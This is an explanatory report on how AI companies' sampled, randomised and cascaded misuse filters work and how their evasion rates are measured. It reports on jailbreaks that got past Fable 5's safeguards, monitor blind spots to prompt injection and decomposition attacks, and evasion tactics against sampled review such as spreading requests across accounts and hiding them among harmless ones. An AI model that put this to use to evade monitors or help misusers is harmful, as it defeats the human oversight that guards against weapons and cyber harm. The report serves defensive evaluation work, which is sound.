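# How often people get past randomised and sampled misuse filters on AI systems

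## What sampled and randomised misuse filters are

A misuse filter is an automated system that an AI company places around a language model to block or flag requests and answers that could help someone cause serious harm. The harms covered here are attacks with biological or chemical weapons and attacks on computer systems. Companies also train the model itself to refuse such requests, and the filter is a backup for when that training fails, for instance because a user has found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards.

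A sampled misuse filter checks a randomly chosen fraction of messages, conversations or accounts. A randomised filter makes decisions that depend on something the user can't see, either a random draw or a secret key. Because chance affects both, it is natural to judge them by their evasion rate, the share of harmful attempts they fail to catch. How to interpret that rate depends a good deal on where the filter sits in the service and who is trying to get past it.

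### The path of a request

One example is ChatGPT agent, a July 2025 system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI trained the underlying model to refuse all requests for help with biological weapons, and to give no detailed, actionable help on dual-use biology (knowledge that serves both medicine and weapons). The company also added a filter that scans every user message, every call the agent makes to outside tools and every final output. A harmful request has to get past both the training and the filter, so we can learn little about the whole system from a test of one layer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that its jailbreak tests ran against the model alone, without the classifiers that guard the public product.

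Filters can check the question, the answer or both. The system in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one classifier for the input and another for the output, each trained on artificial examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could exploit this split by getting the model to word its answer so that it looked harmless when read without the question. They replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which scores the prompt and then scores the answer in small batches as the model produces it, each time in the context of the whole conversation. If the score crosses the threshold partway through an answer, the user does not receive the rest.

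A user whose request is blocked may still get an answer from another model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that when the service blocks a request to Fable 5, the company's strongest general-release model at the time, it tells the user and sends the request to an older, weaker model.

Providers also review use after the fact. OpenAI uses automated tools and human experts on biological threats to scan ChatGPT agent conversations. It bans users who try to build a biological weapon and may notify the police in extreme cases. For GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, OpenAI keeps a running record of each account's risk, with strikes and a route to expert review. Penalties range from a warning to loss of the advanced cyber capabilities to a ban.

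### Blocking and flagging

Blocking means the user never receives the answer, while flagging means the user receives it, the system records it, and someone may act later. The literature uses these terms inconsistently (Cunningham and colleagues use "flag rate" for the share of queries their system refuses), but the difference matters a great deal when a filter uses sampling.

Suppose a company checks one message in ten, chosen at random, with a filter that never makes a mistake. If the filter blocks harmful requests, nine in ten still get through, and a user who is blocked can ask again. If the filter only flags them, a user who needs one answer has the same nine chances in ten of going unnoticed. But a user who needs fifty answers is much more likely to be caught, because a single flag exposes the account and a reviewer can then check the other forty-nine requests. The same sampling rate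 can therefore be nearly useless for blocking but quite effective for finding people with long projects.

This only works if the flag leads to action in time. OpenAI claims that if a harmful answer from ChatGPT agent gets past the blocking layers, its enforcement will detect this and respond before severe harm results. For that claim to hold, review must be fast as well as accurate, because reviewers cannot take back an answer the user already has.

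### Four designs

The simplest design applies a fixed rule to every message. The rule can be complicated, as it is in Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, but the same text always gets the same result. An attacker who finds wording that gets past the filter can keep using it until the company changes the filter.

A sampled filter checks a random fraction of conversations. For example, a hypothetical company with a million conversations a day might select one per cent at random, run its most accurate classifier on those ten thousand, and send the worst to human reviewers. This design is attractive because users can't lower a conversation's chance of being selected by changing its wording, but it leaves 99 per cent of conversations unexamined. The systems that OpenAI and Anthropic describe in detail for these risks instead begin by screening all of the traffic they cover. The companies do use random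 samples for measurement. Anthropic used a random sample of 5,000 conversations to estimate how often its classifiers refused harmless requests, which measures a drawback of the filter but does not itself prevent misuse.

In a cascade, a filter that needs little compute checks everything and passes only suspicious items to one that needs more. The production system of Cunningham and colleagues starts with a "linear probe", which computes a weighted sum of the numbers already present inside the model as it writes. When that sum crosses a threshold, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. About 5.5 per cent of traffic reached the second stage. Because the probe selects suspicious exchanges, a cascade can miss far fewer harmful ones than a random sample of the same size. If the probe picked out 95 per cent of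 harmful exchanges, the first stage would miss only 5 per cent of them, while a random sample would miss 94.5 per cent.

A cascade's weakness is that it misses the same messages every time. If a message looks harmless to the first stage, it never reaches the second, however accurate the second stage is, and sending the message a hundred times doesn't change the result. Companies differ in what the first stage checks for. In OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, it checks only whether the content concerns biology, and a second model reasons about the content to judge whether it is dangerous. Anthropic's first stage checks directly for harmful exchanges.

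The remaining design lets the decision itself depend on chance or on a secret. For example, a filter with a fixed rule might score each message from 0 to 100 for suspicion and block everything from 70 upwards. A randomised version could draw a new threshold between 50 and 90 for each message, so that a message scoring 60 gets through three times in four, while one scoring 95 never does. An attacker whose message is blocked can then send it again and may get it through. Alternatively, the company could hold a secret key, in effect a long random number, that determines which of many possible rules applies. The same message then gets the same result until the company changes the key, so resending a blocked message doesn't help, but a message that gets through once will keep getting through.

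Some filters look random to users but are not. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model that refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts the company judges to be higher risk. Two people could therefore send the same question and get different results without knowing why. The company is selecting accounts by how suspicious they seem, much as a cascade selects messages.

### Why the best filter does not check everything

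The most obvious reason is the amount of computing a filter needs. A strong filter is itself a language model, and it has to process every word that the main model reads or writes. Anthropic's 2025 version increased the computing needed to run the service by 23.7 per cent. A probe avoids almost all of this because it reuses calculations that the main model has already done. In Cunningham and colleagues' example using Google's open Gemma 3 models, a probe on all layers of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word). Running the small 4-billion-parameter version as a separate filter needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

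Savings matter most in the first stage because it runs on all traffic. In an earlier cascade by the same team, the first-stage model was about a third of the size of the second and only about a tenth of traffic went on to the second stage, but the first stage still accounted for roughly 77 per cent of the total compute. The first stage can be crude because a false alarm there leads to a second check, not a refusal.

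Blocking legitimate users by mistake is another drawback, and possibly the one that companies feel most. Anthropic sets its cyber classifiers to block some requests that it believes are probably benign, and calls these requests a "safety margin". A wider margin catches more misuse but annoys more people. Anthropic went further in biology, launching Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier then cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85 per cent in the company's tests. Questions about lab results and symptoms mostly got through after the change, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design did not, so the model remained unusable for professional drug development.

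Human reviewers are scarcer than computing power. OpenAI tested the second-stage monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex on a deliberately difficult set of examples that experts had labelled by hand. The monitor caught 88.8 per cent of the model responses it should have caught, but only 24.1 per cent of the responses it flagged were real cases. Ordinary traffic would give different figures, but OpenAI lists false positives among its remaining risks because they lengthen the review queue and create a "needle-in-a-haystack" problem that can delay the detection of truly malicious users.

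Privacy also limits review after the fact, which requires stored conversations that some business customers will not let a supplier keep. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it let eligible customers use the model with no data retention until it could offer a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Under such terms, a filter can still block messages during a conversation, but a reviewer presumably cannot look back over a month of messages unless the customer cooperates.

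### Who the attackers are

An evasion rate also depends on the kind of attacker. In its threat model for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI considers lone individuals, terrorist organisations and nation states, and treats help to novices separately from help to experts.

The company's formal threshold for dangerous biological capability describes a novice working alone, someone with little training who wants to make a known biological threat. This person would need more than an answer that gets past the filter. Seven experts each spent three to five hours with a version of ChatGPT agent without its refusals. They judged that inexperienced users would still need laboratory skill and critical judgement, though they worried about a resourceful novice who persists. The model also made errors that could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. A novice would struggle to notice such errors because,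 as Anthropic points out, a real attacker can test an answer only by trying to follow it. So the novice's uplift, the added chance of causing harm from using the AI system, may be much smaller than the evasion rate suggests.

Skilled people can judge the answers they receive and make a dangerous question sound ordinary. Anthropic expects sophisticated actors to present dangerous tasks as routine research. However, a person may be skilled in biology but not in jailbreaking, or the reverse.

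An organised group can recruit for both. It can also spread its questions over many accounts, so that no single account looks alarming. OpenAI expects attackers to try using multiple accounts, taking over other people's accounts and returning after a ban, among other methods. A state can do all of this and probably has its own specialists. Anthropic cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, according to which several states likely maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. The model might speed up these states' existing work, and that kind of help is harder to recognise in any one message.

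### Biological, chemical and cyber misuse

Building a biological weapon takes a long time, which helps the defender. OpenAI concludes from its analysis of the steps involved that an attacker would have to question the model persistently over weeks or months. Each question is another chance for a filter to catch something, and the pattern of questions over time may reveal more than any single one. Individual questions can be very hard to judge, though, because legitimate researchers may ask the same ones. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against.

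Companies mostly handle chemical and biological weapons together and focus more on biological ones. OpenAI considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones and uses its biological tests as the indicator for both.

Cyber misuse is harder to separate from legitimate work. A security tester hired to break into a company's network asks much the same questions as an attacker, and the conversation usually doesn't show whether the network's owner gave permission. OpenAI therefore sorts cyber requests into low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use and plainly harmful actions, and asks people who often need high-risk dual-use help to verify their identity. It also distinguishes ordinary cybercrime, such as phishing and opportunistic ransomware, from sustained campaigns of espionage or disruption, and says the risk from campaigns is best assessed over the whole operation. An attacker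 might split a campaign into small steps that each look low-risk, a gap the company calls under-studied.

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. After learning of the report, the US government placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from all users for more than two weeks. Anthropic then tested weaker models, found that they could do the same things, and concluded that the bypass had reached only routine defensive work inside the safety margin. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its test was reasonable. Whether the filter failed depends on whether one counts requests it should have blocked or dangerous help someone obtained.

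## How an evasion rate is defined and measured

Two people can correctly calculate evasion rates from the same red-team exercise log and get results that differ tenfold, because they may count different things or define success differently. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research group GovAI, states that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or how they compare across models.

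### One test, many rates

Suppose 20 testers each spend ten hours trying to get past a filter. Each tester makes 50 attempts. An attempt is one message asking for something on a list of eight harmful requests, and each conversation contains five attempts. Ten of the 1,000 attempts succeed, seven by Ana and three by Ben. Ana's successes cover four of the eight requests, and Ben's cover two, one of which is also among Ana's four. Five testers, including Ana, have an account banned and open another, and Ana succeeds from both of her accounts.

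| What one counts | Successes | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Conversations with at least one success | 6 | 200 | 3% |
| Accounts with at least one success | 3 | 25 | 12% |
| Testers with at least one success | 2 | 20 | 10% |
| Requests on the list that Ana got answered | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| Requests on the list that anyone got answered | 5 | 8 | 62.5% |
| Testers who got all eight answered | 0 | 20 | 0% |

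The rate per attempt helps estimate how much harmful material leaves the service. The rate per tester is closer to the chance that a determined person gets at least one harmful answer, and the share of the list answered is more relevant to a project that needs many answers. A company could also truthfully report that nobody found a universal jailbreak.

The account row can mean the opposite for a filter that only flags messages. If the filter flagged at least one message from each of the 25 accounts, no account evaded it and the evasion rate is 0 per cent, even though three accounts obtained harmful answers.

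Testers can also measure evasion by the time it takes. Say Ana first succeeds after three hours and Ben after eight. Their average is five and a half hours, but this leaves out the 18 people who tried for ten hours without success. All 20 people together spent 191 hours before first succeeding or giving up, which is about one success per 95 hours. The shortest time, three hours, depends heavily on how many people took part. A random half of the testers would have an even chance of not including Ana. The shortest time would then be eight hours, or there would be no success if Ben was also missing.

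Success rates per attempt and per person show the same gap in real contests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that runs open competitions in breaking AI models, covers 4,508 red-teamers who sent about 5.7 million messages to 26 models. They succeeded in 2.8 per cent of attempts, but only 1,179 of them, about 26 per cent, succeeded at all. They sent an average of more than 1,200 messages each, and if every message had the same 2.8 per cent chance, almost anyone who sent that many would have succeeded at least once. So either a minority was much more skilled or a minority sent most of the messages, and probably both.

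An evasion rate can cover one attempt or several. For its chemical and biological tests, Gray Swan reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which was 1.4 per cent on the chemical test for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. For prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, the company counts whether any of 15 attacks works, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives 2.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The two figures can't be compared directly, because a 1.4 per cent chance per attempt would grow to about 19 per cent over 15 independent attempts.

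Cunningham and colleagues count the attack methods that work. They define a "high-risk vulnerability" as an attack that answers more than five of eight target questions in enough detail, and divide the number of these by the number of queries their testers sent. For their production system they report one vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand. This is not the share of messages that got through, because a tester who extracts four of the eight answers adds nothing to the count, and one who finds a working method adds one, however many times the method would work. They also report the hours it took to find each attack. Some of these figures are the testers' own estimates, while the total effort for the production system is the team's estimate from server logs.

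Other studies measure how much money an attack takes. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety research organisation FAR.AI tested four models and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. A cost is easier to relate to real attackers than a percentage, but it depends on what the attacker already knows and on computing prices at the time.

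### What counts as a success

An evasion rate depends at least as much on which requests are tested as on the filter. After Amazon's researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. That figure covers one known technique and is weak evidence of how often the classifier would block techniques that nobody has reported.

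Lists also mix serious requests with mild ones. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Its classifiers for Fable 5 are meant to stop everything in the first two categories, but the company expects many low-risk requests to get through. Suppose 3 of the 60 high-risk requests on a tester's list get through, and 20 of the 40 low-risk ones. The evasion rate is 23 per cent on the whole list but 5 per cent on the requests that the filter is meant to stop. A request's category can also change when a competitor releases a model, because Anthropic treats the search for a software vulnerability as high-risk if other widely available models can't easily find it and as low-risk if they can.

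Someone then has to decide whether an answer is harmful. Human experts can do this, but they are slow and expensive, so Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) used automated grading for biology answers and laboratory protocols in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*. Cunningham and colleagues also automate grading, using a language model to write a list of criteria for each question and further calls to a language model to check how many of them an answer meets. When successes are rare, even a good grader can distort the result. In the invented test, a grader that wrongly counted one in 200 of the 990 failed attempts as successes would add about five false successes to the ten real ones and raise the measured rate by half.

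Cunningham and colleagues count an answer as harmful if it meets at least half as many criteria as the answer of the same model without safeguards. This sensibly avoids attributing the model's own limits to the filter, but it makes the standard depend on the model. If an unguarded model meets 20 of 30 criteria, an attacker needs 10 to succeed. If a stronger model meets 28, the attacker needs 14. An answer that meets 12 is then a success against the older model and a failure against the newer one, although the attacker has learned the same things. The measured evasion rate could therefore fall because the model's unguarded answers about weapons had improved.

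A threshold also doesn't count partial answers. If an attacker gets five answers, each containing a different fifth of what he needs, none reaches half and the evasion rate is zero. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes an alternative from the security company 0DIN, which scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how much prohibited content it contains and combines these scores into a rating from 0 to 10. This counts partial answers but makes the result harder to interpret, since an average score of 20 could mean that every answer was a fifth complete or that one in five was complete.

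Partial answers are a particular problem for filters that check a model's answer while it is being written. In a test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as defeated if the classifier raised a flag at any point in the answer. They note that this may underestimate the attacks' success, presumably because a user could have read something useful before the flag.

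In the same test they used further language-model checks to remove exchanges in which the model had refused. Their rate is therefore conditional on the model having complied, which is the right choice for studying the filter alone. For the whole system, we need both steps:

chance of a harmful answer getting out = chance that the model complies × chance that the filter misses it, given that the model complied

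If the model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests and the filter catches 95 of the remaining 100, the filter's evasion rate is 5 per cent and the system's is 0.5 per cent. Multiplying evasion rates from separate tests of the model and the filter gives the system's rate only if requests that get past the model are no more likely than others to get past the filter. An attacker, however, will look for wording that gets past both.

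A measured evasion rate also depends on how often the model fails without being blocked. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multistage cyber challenges, with five attempts at each. With the filters set for authorised attack-testing teams, they blocked nothing and the model completed 34 of the 50 trials. At a stricter setting for defensive work, it completed four, which is 8 per cent of all trials but about 12 per cent of the number it completed when nothing was blocked.

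An evasion rate also depends on when it was measured, because companies change their filters without announcing it. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a public tracker of how often models refuse biology questions and finds that scores change from one day to the next.

### Comparing two filters

Evasion rates show which of two filters is better at separating harmful from harmless messages only if both have the same false-positive rate, the share of harmless messages wrongly blocked. A company can get almost any evasion rate it wants by moving the threshold for blocking, and a filter that blocks everything has an evasion rate of zero. Suppose filter A misses 10 per cent of harmful messages and wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of harmless ones, while filter B misses 5 per cent and wrongly blocks 1 per cent. If we lower A's threshold until it also blocks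 1 per cent of harmless messages, it may miss only 3 per cent of harmful ones, fewer than B.

LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* shows how misleading a refusal rate can be without this check. LatchBio gave 16 combinations of model and supporting software 61 routine research tasks and 46 tasks that looked like real research but concealed a biological hazard. Refusal rates ran from 1 to 62 per cent on the concealed hazards and from 7 to 74 per cent on the routine work. Many combinations refused routine work about as often as the concealed hazards, or more often. Such a system may stop a fair number of dangerous requests, but mainly because it refuses a lot of biology work in general.

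In most of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues match their filters' refusal rates by setting thresholds so that each classifier refuses 0.1 per cent of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. But filters that match on WildChat can differ on other queries. Two of their systems, both set to 0.1 per cent on WildChat, refused 0.073 and 0.038 per cent of real production traffic, almost a twofold difference. Their linear probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, despite having the same refusal rate on WildChat. A fair comparison of filters against biological weapons should probably match refusal rates on scientists' requests, since those matter most for such filters.

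### When nobody gets through

Companies often report that a test produced no successes. The evasion rate could still be above zero, and a short calculation gives an upper bound on it. Suppose each of n attempts succeeds independently with the same probability p. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5 per cent, because with any higher p, a test would produce no successes less than one time in twenty. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is very close to 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

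The same reasoning applies to hours of testing. If successes arrive at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−rT), and the upper bound on r is 3/T. A test with no successes in 1,000 hours is therefore consistent with a rate of about one success per 333 hours. At that rate, a hundred attackers with ten hours each would average three successes between them. To lower the bound to one per 10,000 hours, a company would need 30,000 hours without a success, or about 15 years of full-time work for one person.

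These figures are optimistic because they rest on the assumption that every attempt or hour has an independent and equal chance of success. If Ana and Ben had missed the invented test, the other 18 testers would have made 900 attempts without a success, giving an upper bound of 3/900, or 0.33 per cent. With Ana and Ben included, the rate was 1 per cent, three times that bound. The bound would have been too low because the 900 attempts came from only 18 people, and the chance of success depended mostly on who was trying.

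One remedy is to count only independent units. If 20 testers spend 50 hours each and none succeeds, the upper bound per hour looks reassuring, but the same result is consistent with up to 14 per cent of such testers being able to break the filter within 50 hours. The Claude Opus 5.5 test has a similar problem. With the filters set for ordinary users, all 50 trials were blocked at the first prompt, which gives an upper bound of about 6 per cent if the trials were independent. But the trials covered only ten challenges, with five attempts at each, and if all five attempts at a challenge tend to end the same way, the bound is nearer 26 per cent. Help Net Security reports no effort to disguise the tasks, so the bound applies to plain requests, not jailbreaks.

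Testers who share methods make the problem worse. If all 20 try variations on one idea and it fails, they learn much less than they would have from 1,000 hours of separate work. Outside the test, sharing can help attackers, since one person can publish a method and thousands can use it.

Attackers improve with practice, so the evasion rate is not constant over time. An attacker may spend days learning how a filter behaves before having any real chance of success. Cunningham and colleagues report one attack that took 100 hours to find and got the model to answer all eight target questions. A test with 50 people working 20 hours each would total 1,000 hours, but it might never have found that attack, because nobody would have worked on it for long enough.

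The bound also applies only to people like the testers. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in about 569,000 queries against an earlier two-stage system. The usual calculation would put the rate below one per 190,000 queries. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bound may still hold for the bounty participants, but it was a poor guide to what skilled attackers could do.

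A test with only one or two successes gives an uncertain estimate of the evasion rate. The production system had one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand. The oldest system in the comparison had 13 in 695,000, or 0.019 per thousand, which falls inside that range. If the two systems were equally strong, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the production system about one time in seven. The production system may well be better, but these counts are weak evidence for it.

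### Counting bypasses and judging their severity

Even a well-measured evasion rate counts every success equally, regardless of severity. A filter that lets through ten explanations of a well-known software flaw scores worse than one that lets through a single working attack on a power grid. To account for severity in cyber misuse, Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale in mid-2026, after the temporary withdrawal of Fable 5. The scale rates jailbreaks from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

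The rating starts from scores on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score is for work at the level of an expert, or help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. If the gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is at level 0.
- Breadth is how many different targets or tasks the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
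- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work to find gets 0.

The evasion rate per attempt affects the score for ease of weaponization. In Anthropic's first outline of the scale, a technique that needs many retries scores low and one that works on the first or second try scores high. The sum of the four scores sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it, for example, if the jailbreak has already produced a critical new vulnerability in widely used software, or if the developer cannot fix the problem quickly.

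Capability gain depends on the date. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a common piece of software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been rated severe. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. This makes sense for measuring how much the model adds to an attacker's abilities, but it also means that ratings in general can fall as freely available models improve, even if no filter gets better and no attack becomes less harmful.

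The most detailed criticism comes from people who work on software vulnerabilities, who have used a similar scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), for nearly two decades. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* calls the four criteria a solid foundation but argues that CVSS scores became a poor guide to what to fix, because they ignore whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and what the affected system does. The same jailbreak is a much smaller problem in a customer-service chatbot than in a model that can operate a company's servers on its own. Kumari's *Explained* reports a similar view from Microsoft, that an incident's consequences should determine its severity, not the technique alone. I think this objection is right about incidents, but a developer often has to rate a jailbreak before knowing where anyone will use it, and can then rate only the technique.

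AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that narrow jailbreaks in high-risk fields are still dangerous, yet a narrow technique loses points on the breadth axis of Anthropic's scale. Assessors can raise a technique's level to account for this, but doing so relies on their judgement, which a common scale was supposed to make less necessary.

Resilient Cyber also objects that the companies whose models are rated would own the scale. It would prefer an owner such as OWASP, a software-security organisation that was already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. (The article's author is a founding member of that project.) The worst outcome, it warns, would be a different scale for every company and regulator. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released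 a shared scale. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it closely resembles Anthropic's draft, with four scores from 0 to 3, and the score for capability gain limits how much the others can change the result. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime. A shared scale makes it less likely that each company will use its own, but the companies would still set the standard for their own models.

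## What probability theory says about checking only a sample

If a company checks a random sample of messages, we can calculate the evasion rate per attacker from the evasion rate per message. The results can look very reassuring, so it matters which of the calculation's assumptions hold. The calculation applies to filters that flag messages, but filters that block them need a different one to account for repeated attempts.

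### The basic formula

Suppose a company checks a random fraction s of all messages, and its checker has recall r. To notice a particular harmful message, the company has to pick it and the checker has to recognise it, which happens with probability s × r. The message therefore escapes with probability 1 − sr. If every message has the same independent chance, a person who sends n harmful messages escapes notice altogether with probability

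(1 − sr)^n

With s = 5 per cent and r = 80 per cent, each message has a 96 per cent chance of escaping. The person's chance of escaping falls to 66 per cent after 10 messages, 13 per cent after 50 and under 2 per cent after 100.

So sampling works much better against long projects than against someone who needs a single answer. Doubling the sample to 10 per cent would cut the chance of escape after 50 messages from 13 per cent to about 1.5 per cent, but the chance after one message would fall only from 96 to 92 per cent. Even if the company checked every message, this checker would miss one in five.

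Computer scientists use the same arithmetic to audit cloud services. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) shows how a customer can check random blocks of a file to test whether a server still holds it, without downloading the whole file. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies random checks to companies that sell access to a language model and might secretly run a cheaper one. In the paper's example, the company cheats on 10 per cent of requests and the test detects only 1 per cent of those cases, so each check has a one in a thousand chance of catching the company. About 3,000 checks still give a 95 per cent chance of catching it at least once, however many requests it handles.

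*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers a provider that tampers with 100 out of 1,000 blocks of computation. A customer who checks ten blocks at random has about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one that was tampered with. The paper concludes that the provider's best strategy is to tamper with as few blocks as possible. By the same logic, an attacker who knows that a company samples messages should ask the model only for what he can't find elsewhere, and put as much as he can into each message.

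These parallels did not test misuse filters, and they make sampling look more effective than it would be against misuse. Jin and colleagues' auditor can check a calculation by repeating it and comparing the results, but repeating a question about virology would not show a reviewer whether the person asking means harm. Storage services can also use redundant data to repair small amounts of damage that a random check misses, but nobody can take back a dangerous answer.

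### When one flag is not enough

In the formula, a single flag is enough to expose an attacker, but checkers also flag harmless messages. Suppose a million honest users each send 200 messages a month, the company checks 5 per cent of them, and the checker wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of those. The company would get about 10,000 false flags a month, nearly all on different accounts.

If reviewers can't investigate that many people, the company might wait until an account has two flags before investigating it. If false flags fell at random, only about 50 honest users a month would get two. However, an attacker who sends 50 harmful messages has a 40 per cent chance of getting fewer than two flags, compared with a 13 per cent chance of getting none. After 100 messages, the chance of getting fewer than two is still 9 per cent. False flags also won't fall at random, because a virologist's account,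 for example, may get many of them.

False flags also give attackers a reason to hide harmful requests among ordinary ones. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) analyses a similar problem, in which a service secretly answers a fraction ε of queries with a different model. The number of checks needed to detect this grows in proportion to 1/ε if the signs of substitution are clear, and to 1/ε² if genuine answers often show the same signs. If the share of substituted answers falls to a tenth of its earlier value, an auditor therefore needs ten times as many checks in the first case and a hundred times as many in the second.

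### Disguises that the checker never recognises

Even when the company picks each message independently, the checker's mistakes won't be independent, because an attacker who finds a disguise that works will keep using it.

Suppose half of all attackers use a disguise that the checker never recognises, and its recall on the other half's messages is 80 per cent. Average recall is then 40 per cent. The table shows the share of attackers who escape notice when the company checks 5 per cent of messages.

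| Harmful messages sent by each attacker | 80% recall on everyone | 40% recall on everyone | 80% recall on half, 0% on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| 10 | 66% | 82% | 83% |
| 50 | 13% | 36% | 56% |
| 100 | 2% | 13% | 51% |
| 200 | 0.03% | 2% | 50% |

A company that measured an average recall of 40 per cent and put it into the formula would expect 13 per cent of attackers to escape after 100 messages, but 51 per cent would. After ten messages the predicted and actual rates are almost the same, so a short test would probably not reveal the problem. Checking every message wouldn't fix it, because the escape rate would still settle at 50 per cent and would get there sooner.

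This example is extreme, but any variation in recall between attackers makes the true escape rate higher than the one calculated from average recall, because (1 − sr)^n is a convex function of r when n is greater than 1. As the company catches attackers, people with the disguise also make up a growing share of those left. After 100 messages, they are about 98 per cent of the attackers it hasn't noticed.

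Researchers have found blind spots nearly this complete. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built about 6,200 artificial transcripts of AI agents at work. Some contained decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking steps, and others contained prompt injections. The researchers measured each monitor by AUC, the chance that it scores a random harmful transcript higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. One monitor, which read the whole conversation and judged the intent behind the tasks, scored 0.96 on decomposition attacks and 0.52 on injections.

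When the researchers had the same model judge the agent's actions instead, it scored 0.95 and 0.985, so this blind spot was easy to fix once found. Disguises that only the attacker knows about are a harder problem for a company, and Pramod and colleagues warn that their results don't measure robustness against a deliberate adversary.

### Messages, conversations or accounts

A company that can check 5 per cent of its traffic could check scattered messages, whole conversations or everything that certain accounts send. Suppose an attacker sends 50 harmful messages from one account, in ten conversations of five, and the checker has an 80 per cent chance of catching each one it checks, independently of the others.

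If the company samples messages, the attacker escapes 13 per cent of the time, as before. If it samples conversations, it has ten chances to pick one of the attacker's, and the attacker escapes 60 per cent of the time, even though the company will almost certainly recognise at least one of the five messages in any conversation it picks. If it samples accounts, it has one chance, and the attacker escapes 95 per cent of the time. Sampling messages works better because further hits in the same conversation add very little to the first.

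The advantage of sampling single messages shrinks if a message is hard to judge by itself. Pramod and colleagues tested a monitor that judged each of the agent's actions without seeing the rest of the conversation, and it flagged 78.4 per cent of transcripts with decomposition attacks. When it could also read the conversation so far, it flagged 94.3 per cent. (In both cases the monitor was allowed to flag up to 10 per cent of harmless transcripts, far more than a company could tolerate on ordinary traffic.) In the example of 50 messages, a gain of that size wouldn't justify sampling conversations instead. Conversations would become the better choice only if recall on single messages fell below about 20 per cent, and accounts only if it fell below about 2 per cent.

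Recall can be that low when every question could have come from an honest scientist and only the pattern of questions reveals the attacker. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* gives a general rule for an inspector dividing limited effort between two parties. If each extra unit of effort adds less to the chance of detection than the one before, the inspector should spread the effort over both. If each unit adds more, as when a pattern emerges only after a lot of reading, the inspector should pick one party at random and concentrate on it.

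A company that samples accounts can also draw a new sample every week. If it reads everything that a fresh 5 per cent of accounts send each week, an attacker who works for ten weeks has a 60 per cent chance of escaping review, the same as with ten conversations. An attacker who spreads messages across several accounts doesn't lower the chance that message sampling produces a flag, but the flag then exposes only a few of the messages unless the company can link the accounts.

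### The cost of delay

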